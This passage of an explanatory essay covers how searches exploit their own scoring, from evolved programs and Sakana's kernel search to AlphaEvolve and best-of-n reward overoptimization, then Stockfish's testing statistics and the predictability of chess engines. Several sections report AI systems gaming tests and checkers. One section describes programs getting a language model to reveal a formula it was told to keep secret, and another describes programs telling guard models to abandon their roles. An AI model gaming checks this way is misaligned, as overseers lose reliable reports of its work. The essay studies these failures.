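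In the Go Magic interview, he gives another example of a rule of thumb that fails on loops. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't protect the group, if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. But when the group forms a ring, the stones on either side of the eye may be connected through the rest of the ring, so an eye that looks false can be real. Human players also get this wrong at first, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

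Self-play is the first reason to attribute the weakness to the whole program. The network learns from games between copies of the program, in which a search that relies on the network chooses the moves. If both copies misjudge rings, neither will attack them correctly, and the games will contain few examples of a ring losing. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause because their vision transformer, which had a different structure but the same kind of training, showed the same weakness. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, and their experiment can't separate the effects of self-play from problems that affect neural networks in general.

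The search also takes both its priors and its estimates from one network. Errors in one would do less harm if the other were accurate, because good priors could still lead the search to the capture and good estimates could reveal the danger early. In cyclic positions, however, both tend to fail together. In AlphaGo's fourth game, the two errors occurred one after the other. AlphaGo overlooked Lee's move until he played it because the move's prior was very low, and the value network then gave wrong estimates for the positions that followed.

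The evidence suggests that the misjudgement comes from the network and persists because of how the whole program learns. Retraining the network on cyclic positions corrects most of the errors without any change to the search. But ordinary self-play does not supply those positions, so somebody has to find them first. In the nine rounds of alternating training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

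## Program-writing searches that exploit their own scoring

Researchers found KataGo's weakness by training a second program to beat it. A search can similarly expose faults in its own scoring, even when nobody intends it to. This is most visible in systems that search over programs or designs and keep whatever scores best.

### Propose, run, score, select

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is a current example. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe how they used it on 67 mathematical problems. It repeats four steps:

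1. Propose: a language model takes some of the better programs so far and writes altered versions of them.
2. Run: the system runs each new program for a fixed time.
3. Score: an evaluator, usually a piece of ordinary code supplied by the user, gives the result a number.
4. Select: the programs with the higher scores become the raw material for the next round.

Most of the programs AlphaEvolve wrote for these problems ran searches of their own. Each had a time limit, such as 100 seconds, to find the best graph, polygon or packing it could. One call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of candidates.

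A program-writing search has no opponent to expose a wrong score, so the error stands until a person looks closely at the winning program. In chess, an engine that misjudges a position eventually loses a game because of it.

### Evolved programs before language models

Earlier systems of this kind, called evolutionary algorithms, made random changes instead of asking a language model for them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who had worked with these algorithms.

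In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid creatures won by falling over. The scoring code had no bug, since a falling creature does move quickly. Sims had to let the creatures settle before he started measuring.

GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

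In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They exploited a bug in the simulator by applying so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the plane or the pilot. Feldt suspected the simulator because the results were too good for such a hard problem.

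Fixing one fault in the scoring does not always stop a search from exploiting another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the next best-scoring arrangements broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up the collaboration.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions, so they are poor evidence of how often such things happen. The outcomes also seem more predictable in hindsight than they were. It is easy to see why an empty list passes a sorting test once GenProg has produced one, but the people who wrote the test hadn't thought of it.

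### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI published a much larger search of this kind. Neural networks run on graphics processors through small programs called kernels, and few people can write very fast ones. Sakana's system, the AI CUDA Engineer, took an operation written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and searched for a faster kernel that did the same calculation.

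*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models first translated the operation into a working kernel. In each later round, the system showed the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for new proposals. It compared each proposal's output with PyTorch's and timed the ones that matched. Sakana reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times among those 186. For a few operations it claimed speed-ups of 50 times or more.

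Other people soon tried the kernels, and one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle error in the code, and said Sakana should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave wildly different results. Sakana published a postmortem the same week. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company as admitting that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases.

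*Kevin* (2025), a paper on a kernel-writing system, describes a fault in KernelBench's test code. The test ran PyTorch's version first and then the new kernel, whose output could be placed in the memory that still held the correct answer. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer therefore passed. The fix was to run the new kernel first. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Scaling Intelligence Lab, also lists kernels that do nothing and pass because of reused memory.

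On its own, this bug in the test code would only have let some wrong kernels through. But the search rewarded speed, and a kernel that skips the work is faster than any kernel that does it. Once such a kernel passed, it was also likely to appear at the fast end of the list of examples given to the language models to build on in the next round. The selection and prompting made the bug's effect much worse, even though both worked as designed.

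Seven months later, Sakana's researchers returned to the problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A new version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 when the researchers left out tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times, and a few values that large can greatly raise an average. The evaluation group METR had counted about 40 flawed tasks in the full benchmark. If the researchers left out 40 of their 200 tasks, those 40 must have had an average speed-up of about 9.7 times.

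These figures can't be used to correct the February ones, because the system had changed. The February median was also less sensitive to a few extreme values than an average would have been. Later researchers have had to check the old kernels themselves. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its results with Sakana's on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers took Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel, reviewed it for gaming, and moved on to the next fastest if it failed.

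### A fault that affects one candidate in 10,000

Sakana's evaluation code had a fault that a small trial could easily have missed. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 triggers a scoring fault that gives it top marks, and that candidates are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of n candidates triggers it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

| Candidates tried | Chance of at least one false top mark |
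|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If about one candidate program in 10,000 gets the top score by exploiting the scoring, and no legitimate program can score as high, a search over 100 candidates will still return a legitimate program 99% of the time. A builder who tests the search at that size will probably see nothing wrong. The same search over 100,000 candidates will almost always return a worthless program that exploits the scoring. In the pathological game trees that Beal and Nau studied, deeper search amplified ordinary errors, but here a larger search only has to reach one rare error.

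Testing at small scale can't rule this out. As a rule of thumb, if T candidates are tested and none shows a fault, we can exclude with 95% confidence only faults that affect more than about 3 in T candidates. Testing 100 clean candidates therefore excludes only faults that affect more than about 3% of them, and excluding a fault that affects one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. But for a search of 100,000 candidates to have less than a 1% chance of a false winner, the fault must affect fewer than one candidate in 10 million. Confirming this by random testing would take about 30 million clean candidates, 300 times as many as the search uses.

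A fault that is unlikely to appear in one small search can become likely over many. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a system that runs 50 to 300 experiments on each kernel problem. If one attempt in 10,000 triggered a fault, a run of 300 would have only a 3% chance of triggering it. Over 250 problems that share the same test code, the system would make 75,000 attempts, and about seven problems would have a false winner.

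Real candidates are not independent, which can make the true risk higher or lower. Suppose an exploit needs two unlikely changes, each with a chance of one in 10,000. Independent candidates would make both changes together about once in 100 million tries. But if the first change raises the score a little, selection keeps it, and the search needs only about 20,000 tries on average, 10,000 for each change. The risk can be lower when a language model keeps proposing nearly the same program, because the search then explores fewer different programs.

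The fault rate also depends on which model writes the candidates. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded searches by 15 language models on eight tasks. Models with similar first-attempt success often searched very differently and ended with very different results. Finding no faults in a test with one model is therefore weak evidence that another model will produce none.

### AlphaEvolve and loosely written checkers

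A checker for a mathematical problem often has to replace an exact condition with an approximate one. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited such approximations. They mention, for example, testing only certain points to check that something is positive everywhere. Suppose the checker tests a function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) would pass because it equals 1 at all of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

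Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, wrote in a blog post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the verification code. He gave the example of a problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample, a polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it, but the first checker accepted distances that were only approximately equal.

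That is too forgiving, as a simple construction shows. Eight vertices can be placed in two bunches of four, one unit apart, with each bunch a thousandth of a unit wide. From any vertex, the four in the other bunch are nearly the same distance away, because moving a point sideways by a small amount s changes its distance by only about s²/2. Here the distances differ by at most 0.0000005, so a checker with a tolerance of one in a million would accept the polygon as a counterexample, although the distances are not equal.

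The researchers changed the score to divide the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. Squeezing the vertices together no longer helped, because the error and the square of the side shrink at about the same rate. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every vertex had three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

The researchers guarded against similar exploits in other problems. When AlphaEvolve searched for cylinders that all touch each other, it could have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders that met extremely far away, so the checker required them to meet inside a box. When it arranged points and lines, the researchers restricted the points to whole-number coordinates, which avoids rounding but also excludes some legitimate arrangements.

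Language models were even less reliable as checkers. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden formula by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it. The model had instructions to answer only simple questions and keep the formula secret, but the best programs got it to reveal the formula anyway. The researchers then limited its answers to yes or no.

In another experiment, three cheap models played the guards in a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110. AlphaEvolve soon found a correct strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models misunderstood complicated questions. Later programs used clearer questions and earned more. The program that finally earned the full $110 relied on an exploit, telling the guards to abandon their roles.

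AlphaEvolve still found real results despite the exploits. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. One reason is that mathematicians can inspect a polygon or a set of points after the search, without relying on the score that selected it.

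### Best-of-n selection from language models

The simplest search of this kind, best-of-n selection, has no rounds. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a scorer rates them, and the program returns the highest-rated one. The scorer is often a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so a larger n gives the program more chances to find an answer that the scorer overrates.

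Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much this matters. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model stand in for the true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and selected answers with the smaller models. They could then compare the score used for selection with the "true" score. The true score first rose with more selection and later fell, and it followed the formula

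true quality = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the results, and the original model's average answer counts as 0. The distance d is the square root of the divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers differ from what the original model would normally write. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula has its peak at d = α/(2β), where the quality is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the whole gain is gone. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

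| Answers generated | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

True quality peaks at about 150 answers. After that, it falls while the reward model's score continues to rise. The fall is slow because d grows slowly with n.

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent random error, and both follow bell curves. Selecting for a high score then favours both quality and lucky errors, in proportion to how much each varies. If they vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real, however large n becomes. For quality to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, such as large errors that occur mostly among unusual answers. A scoring fault that gives the top score to one candidate in 10,000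 is an extreme case.

This kind of failure was broadly predictable. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it with n up to 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Reward models trained on more comparisons gave better results and were harder to exploit. But they measured quality throughout with another reward model, whose scores may differ from human judgments on the unusual answers that matter most here.

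*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes a different formula, which takes account of the amount of training data. It states that performance grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the divergence allowed. The formula fitted experiments with a much larger stand-in for human judgment, for best-of-n and for another method of selection. Once K exceeds log M, more selection brings no further gain unless the reward model gets more data. More data helps only slowly, though. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the ceiling by about 41%.

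This formula levels off where Gao's falls. The difference matters when choosing n, because extra samples would only waste computing power under this formula but would make the answers worse under Gao's. The 2026 paper derives its formula as an upper limit on performance, so a particular method may do worse. According to its introduction, performance can either level off or get worse.

### Limits, stricter checks and held-out tests

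A builder who has a few human judgments can estimate where true quality peaks and stop there. In best-of-n, the builder chooses n by judged quality instead of the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues found that penalizing divergence from the original model, a common alternative in reinforcement learning, worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the quality reached at a given divergence. Stopping early is more useful against errors that build up gradually than against a rare scoring fault, which may not occur in the judged sample.

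Kernel researchers have mostly tightened the checks. *AutoKernel* tests each kernel on five sets of inputs, looks for invalid numbers, and repeats the calculation three times to check that the result stays the same before measuring speed. Sakana's new test code varies the starting values and measures running time in several ways. It also uses language models to screen kernels before testing them. In trials on small sets of kernels, these models classified between 73% and 82% correctly.

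That level of accuracy can save time but wouldn't protect a large search by itself. Suppose a search of 100,000 candidates produces ten false winners, and a screening step has an independent 20% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 89%, and selection then favours it over all the legitimate candidates.

Held-out tests use inputs the search never had access to. Some of Sakana's kernels worked only on the benchmark's inputs. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a held-out test and proposes generating inputs of other shapes automatically. In an example that involved no cheating, AlphaEvolve was working on a tiling problem for n by n grids from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the researchers scored its programs only when n was a perfect square. One program found the best tiling for every perfect square, but its results for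 other values of n were inconsistent.

Researchers now also use such tests to study the problem. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyses thousands of attempts by three leading language models to speed up code, and checks the results on tasks the models could not access. Gaming also occurs outside long evolutionary searches. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested programming assistants and observed OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explicitly gaming the tests.

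A held-out test loses its value if its results guide the search. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and removed the ones that had become faster. Copying speed later began to rise again because the test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying in response to them. Ofria made the test inputs random, like those in the normal environment, but organisms that used their faster methods only some of the time could still pass the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of organisms copied itself in the normal environment.

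Mathematicians can sometimes replace the test with a proof. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on three problems, treats the system's output as conjectures or proof sketches and leaves people to prove the general result. Georgiev and colleagues automated the proof step for one of their problems, which was to find small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a construction in three dimensions, a second AI system wrote a proof that it worked, and a third turned the proof into a form a computer could check line by line. In four and five dimensions, the researchers had to check the proofs by hand.

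## Stockfish: what can be forecast and what has to be tested

Stockfish's developers improve their engine much as AlphaEvolve improves programs, by proposing changes and keeping the ones that score well. But people write most of the changes, and the score comes from games between the old version and the new one. Anyone can read all the code, yet the developers rarely accept a change to how the engine plays without testing it, because ideas that seem sensible often fail the tests.

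### How a change gets accepted

The games run on Fishtest, a system started in 2013 that uses volunteers' computers. The Chessprogramming Wiki listed 2,226 testers and 363 developers in July 2024. Each volunteer's machine compiles the two versions, plays a batch of games and sends the results to a server, which controls when the test stops.

Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a guide for contributors, describes two stages of testing. In the first, each side has 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move. A change that passes goes on to games with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. If it passes again, the maintainers review the code and may still reject it.

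In both stages, the number of games depends on the results. Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses about the change, for example that it gains nothing and that it gains 2 points. After each batch, the server calculates how likely the results are under each hypothesis and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The change passes if this number reaches +2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. Since 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 95 ÷ 5, a change whose true gain equals the lower hypothesis has about a 5% chance of passing, and one whose true gain equals the higher hypothesis has about a 95% chance.

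The points are in "normalized" Elo, which divides the average advantage by how much results vary from game to game. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* recommends it because it makes the expected length of a test independent of the openings and the share of draws. In recent tests, two normalized points equal about one ordinary Elo point.

Fishtest plays each opening twice, with colours reversed, and treats the two games as a pair. With bounds of 0 and 2, a pair won by 1½–½ adds about 0.0115 to the total, and a pair lost by the same score subtracts the same amount. Every pair also subtracts about 0.00003, because a change that gained 2 points would win slightly more often than it lost. To pass, a change therefore needs to win about 256 more pairs than it loses, plus another 29 for every 10,000 pairs played.

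Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025), one of the site's many pages that reproduce the developers' notes, gives bounds of 0 and 2 for the short test and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long one. For a change that gains the same amount in short and long games, the chances of passing are roughly:

| True gain in ordinary Elo | Short test | Long test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
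| 0.5 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 1 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 99% | 99% |

So worthless changes almost never get in, but Fishtest also rejects about nine in ten of the changes that would gain half a point.

Stockfish's guides give no overall pass rate, and such a rate would depend heavily on which ideas people submit. The *Fishtest faq* suggests a limit of four or five attempts at an idea, because with enough attempts one version would eventually pass by luck. If five versions are all worthless, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes the short test, but only a 0.3% chance that one passes both the short and long tests.

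### Why one Elo point takes 230,000 games

A player who is one Elo point stronger has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−1/400)) = 0.50144

The advantage is about 0.0014 of a point per game, while single results are 0, ½ or 1. When half the games are drawn, the spread (the standard deviation of a single result) is about 0.35. The average of N games has a spread of 0.35 ÷ √N, and a 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a margin of one Elo point,

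N = (1.96 × 0.35 ÷ 0.00144)² ≈ 227,000

Halving the margin takes four times as many games. A margin of ten points takes only about 2,300, so people who test a large change at home need far fewer.

Pairing the games roughly halves the number needed. Fishtest uses openings that favour one side, so White often wins both games of a pair. Each engine then has a win and a loss, which add noise if counted separately but make a 1–1 tie if counted as a pair. In the November 2025 test, the spread per game was about 0.36 without pairing and about 0.25 with it. With pairing, reducing the margin of error to one Elo point takes about 116,000 games.

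The sequential test saves games when a change is clearly good or bad, but many changes are neither. If the true gain is halfway between the bounds, the test needs about 260,000 games on average. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20241113-1912* (2024) records a change that let the engine shorten its search of less promising moves by fractions of a ply. The change needed 241,024 games to pass the short test, with 62,616 wins and 62,001 losses. Blass's *SPRT questions* quotes an older test that was still undecided after 233,707 games.

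According to Stockfish's developers, four short games take one processor core about two minutes, and four long ones about twelve. At that rate, one core would need 80 days for 230,000 short games and about 16 months for the same number of long ones, so a developer could not judge a one-point change by watching the engine play.

The developers also warn against adding up the measured gains of accepted changes. Lucky test results make a change more likely to pass, so these gains are too high on average. When the developers later test the current version against an older release, the total gain is usually smaller than the sum.

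### Changes that work only in some conditions

A new training method for Stockfish's neural network unexpectedly slowed the engine down. The developers wanted to save memory and make training about 5% faster, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026). In the old network, more than 60% of certain internal values were zero, and the engine could skip those zeros. In the new network, only 50% to 52% were zero, so the engine could skip fewer.

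The new network failed the short test after 376,800 games, with 97,403 wins and 98,082 losses, a deficit of about 0.6 Elo. The test used looser bounds of −1.75 and +0.25, which Fishtest applies when a change has some other advantage and only needs to avoid weakening the engine. When the developers limited the games by the amount of searching instead of by the clock, the network passed after 22,812 games. It also passed timed tests at two much longer time limits, where its better evaluations outweighed the lost speed. The developers adopted it, but wrote that they didn't know what caused the lower share of zeros or the apparent improvement in longer games.

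The November 2025 change gave Stockfish new search settings, which the developers chose after switching to a different network. Among other things, the new settings made some pruning and extensions more aggressive. They failed the short test, losing 103 more games than they won out of 108,320, but passed the long test and two even longer ones. The search code worked as before with the new network, but the best values for its settings had changed.

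A change can also pass a test in short games and fail one in long games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) describes a fix that stops the engine from overwriting a checkmate it has already found with an ordinary evaluation. The fix passed the short test after 134,144 games, then failed the long one after 75,360. The developers accepted it anyway, because on a set of 6,554 positions it found 3,437 mates, 100 more than before.

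Syzygy tablebases, which give Stockfish perfect information about endgames, have also become less useful to it. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements on the project's wiki, compares versions with and without tablebases for endings with up to six pieces. The tablebases added about 16 Elo to Stockfish 11, 7 to Stockfish 12, which introduced the neural network, and 3 to Stockfish 15. In Stockfish 17.1 they added only about 1 Elo, which is within the margin of error. The gain presumably shrank because the network had learned to evaluate most of those endings well without looking them up.

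Developers sometimes remove parts of the engine. Stockfish added a second, smaller network in version 16.1 and removed it in version 19, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026. According to Stockfish, the small network had performed poorly in some positions. Removals only have to meet the looser bounds because simpler code is valuable in itself. One simplification in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1810* (2025) passed its short test after 236,896 games, with 61,683 wins and as many losses.

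Contributors may also combine two small changes that failed separately but had positive or nearly positive scores. If the pair passes, that does not show that the changes help only in combination. Two independent changes that each add half an Elo point would each pass both stages only 9% of the time, but together they would add one point and pass 77% of the time. To show that the changes interact, someone would have to measure all four versions (with neither change, with each one alone and with both) in enough games to distinguish fractions of an Elo point.

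### How strength rises with search

The effects of small increases in speed are much easier to forecast. Stockfish's developers use a rule that each 1% of extra speed gains about 2.1 Elo in short games and 1.4 in long ones, which they found held up well on Fishtest. The effect of extra processor cores was also consistent. Eight threads gained about 83% as many Elo points as eight times the thinking time on one thread in the short games, and 82% in the long games.

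Larger increases in search depth have improved play in a rough pattern since the early 1980s, when Ken Thompson played versions of Belle, the chess machine he built with Joe Condon at Bell Labs, against each other at different depths. In his first experiment, each extra ply added about 200 Elo points or more. In the second, which went up to nine plies, the gain shrank from more than 300 points for the fifth ply to about 120 for the ninth.

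Stockfish shows a similar decline, but only after the first several plies:

| Depths compared | Elo gained by the deeper search |
|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 92 |
| 4 and 3 | 146 |
| 5 and 4 | 109 |
| 8 and 7 | 191 |
| 10 and 9 | 162 |
| 12 and 11 | 89 |
| 15 and 14 | 67 |
| 18 and 17 | 52 |

Someone who had measured only the first eight plies would have predicted that the gains would keep growing. Search depth in a modern engine is also only nominal. Stockfish 10 has to search about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach a depth of 49 from the starting position, so a forecast in plies doesn't carry over from one version to another. Still, the gain is similar in at least one other engine. Linscott, in *sprt and margin of error*, quotes a test by Larry Kaufman in which Komodo searching eight plies beat itself searching seven by 149 wins to 30, with 94 draws, a difference of about 160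 Elo.

These are averages over many games, so they don't contradict the finding that deeper search gives worse decisions in some chess endgames.

Thinking time gives a more comparable scale, but the value of extra time depends on the length of the game. The developers played Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 and gave the older version extra time. When Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds, increasing Stockfish 14's time from 10 seconds to 40 cut its deficit from 165 Elo to 42, or about 62 points per doubling. Stockfish 14 needed a little more than six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to draw level. When Stockfish 17 had 60 seconds, increasing Stockfish 14's time from 60 seconds to 240 gained only 38 points per doubling. Stockfish 14 was still 46 points behind with eight times as much time, and the developers estimated that it would need about 16 times as much to draw level. In the 10-second games,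 it needed less extra time when the openings were more balanced.

Programmers used to expect differences between engines to shrink in longer games. Stockfish 10's gain over Stockfish 9 did shrink, from 71 points in short games to 66 in long ones, but Stockfish 9's gain over Stockfish 8 grew from 58 to 69.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to explain Stockfish's progress from 2013 to 2024 by the number of tests its developers ran. They first converted Elo gains into gains in software efficiency, meaning how much less computing the engine needed to play equally well, and got an average growth of 55% a year. They then fitted the equation

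growth rate of efficiency = θ × A^(−0.476) × I^0.392

in which A is the efficiency already reached, I is the number of tests per day and θ is a constant. Doubling the number of tests makes progress about 31% faster, since 2^0.392 ≈ 1.31, but progress slows as the engine improves. When they fitted the equation to the first 80% of the data, it predicted the rest somewhat better than a version that ignored testing.

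The forecast has weak points, some of which Erdil and colleagues mention. The number of tests may not be what causes the improvement, because developers may run more tests when an area looks promising. The neural network introduced in 2020 produced a sudden jump that their simulations seldom matched, and they deliberately included it in the data used for fitting. Their conversion also assumes that a doubling of speed is always worth about 99 Elo points. That agrees with the 1% rule for long games, but not with the 38 points measured for a large increase in time. If a doubling is worth less than they assumed, the software improved by more than they calculated.

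### Forecasts from small games to larger ones

Andy Jones extended such forecasts to games of different sizes in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He used Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. He trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and compared their strength with the computing power used to train them.

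On each board, the best programs at first played at random, then gained about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in computing, and finally levelled off at perfect play. In the middle range, by the Elo formula, a program with twice its opponent's computing scores about 70%. Each increase in board size raised the computing needed for perfect play about sevenfold. The rate of gain in the middle range was the same on every board, so Jones could use results from small boards to predict those on larger ones.

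He suggested a simple model for the slope. Suppose each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power, and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time, and one with ten times as many wins ten times out of eleven, a difference of 400 Elo. That is quite close to the measured 500, although the model includes nothing about Hex. Perhaps average strength is easier to forecast than individual moves because it depends so little on the details of the game.

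Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar regularities in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). They trained AlphaZero programs to play Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate parts of the board. With enough training, playing strength rose as a power law of network size, at almost the same rate in both games. They estimated from these results that DeepMind's Go and chess networks had been much too small for the computing power used to train them.

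A 2024 paper reported that larger networks could play worse in checkers and the African board game Oware, contrary to the trend in Connect Four and Pentago. It linked this to how often each position occurs in training. In checkers and Oware, unlike the other games, many of the most common positions were from the end of the game. Larger networks learned those better and the important early positions less well. Extrapolating from Connect Four and Pentago would not have predicted the decline, though it is consistent with how often the positions occur in the training data.

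### Wiener, Samuel and the designer's foresight

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in the journal *Science* in May 1960 that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this could make them dangerous as well as effective. He accepted that people might in principle come to understand every part of a machine's behaviour, but warned that this could take much longer than the machine needs to act, so criticism might come only after the machine had finished.

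Arthur Samuel of IBM replied in the same journal that September. He had written a checkers program that adjusted its own evaluation function, and had reported a year earlier that such a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. He still rejected Wiener's argument. He wrote that a machine has no will of its own and that, apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in. In his view, any goals it appears to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied.

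Both claims can be true of Samuel's program. Its moves followed entirely from the rules he wrote and the games it played, but that doesn't mean he knew what they would be. Similarly, the theorems of geometry all follow from its axioms, but mathematicians took centuries to find some of them. Samuel had a good reply to the idea that a machine acts on its own intentions, but he did not answer Wiener's point about time, which the Fishtest results support. Stockfish's developers supplied the new training method, but they had to try it to learn how it affected the engine's speed and its play in longer games.

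*Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, distinguishes predicting a chess player's moves from predicting who will win. If you could predict every move Kasparov would make, you could play as well as he does by making those moves yourself, so a weaker player can't predict them all. But a weaker player can confidently predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary player, without knowing how, because he is trying to win and is good at it.

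In long games with equal time and openings that favoured one side, Stockfish 17 won 30,376 pairs of games against Stockfish 14 and lost 195. Anyone who knew the two versions' ratings could have predicted nearly all the winners without being able to predict the moves of any game.

The argument about moves applies only to someone without a copy of the program, since anyone with a copy can run it, and only to predicting all the moves. Erdogan Günes correctly predicted Rybka's pawn sacrifice though he was much weaker than Rybka, because a bad move can be easier to foresee than a good one. Ratings can also mislead when the opponent has found a specific weakness. KataGo's results against other programs and professionals gave no reason to expect that an amateur would beat it.

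### What complexity theory proves

Mathematicians have proved that chess is hard in a precise sense, but this may not settle whether a chess program is predictable. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an n × n board, with more pieces on larger boards and no fifty-move rule. They showed that deciding whether a player can force a win is EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem in time exponential in some power of n, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other solvable in such time. Some of those problems provably need exponential time, so no method can decide every position of generalised chess in time that grows only as a fixed power of n.

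The theorem concerns boards of increasing size, but an ordinary board has 64 squares and a finite number of positions, so a complete table could in principle give the answer to each position in a single step. Nobody can build that table for chess, but the theorem doesn't rule out a cleverer method for a board of this size. Generalised checkers is also EXPTIME-complete, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that ordinary checkers is a draw if both sides play correctly.

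The theorem also concerns perfect play, which Stockfish doesn't attempt. Predicting the move that a given version will choose after searching 10 million positions on one thread takes no longer than running that search, but it is not known whether a much faster method exists. Another result, the time hierarchy theorem, implies that no single method can predict the output of every program on every input much faster than running the program. There may still be a faster method for a particular program.

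In the game of Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A minimax program would have to search an enormous tree when the heaps are large, but anyone can find the winning moves by writing the heap sizes in binary and combining them with exclusive-or, the operation that engines use for their hash keys. If the result is zero, the player to move will lose against perfect play. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5 the result is 2, and the only move that leaves zero is to take two counters from the heap of 3. You can therefore predict the first move of any perfect Nim program from that position without running it or looking at its code.

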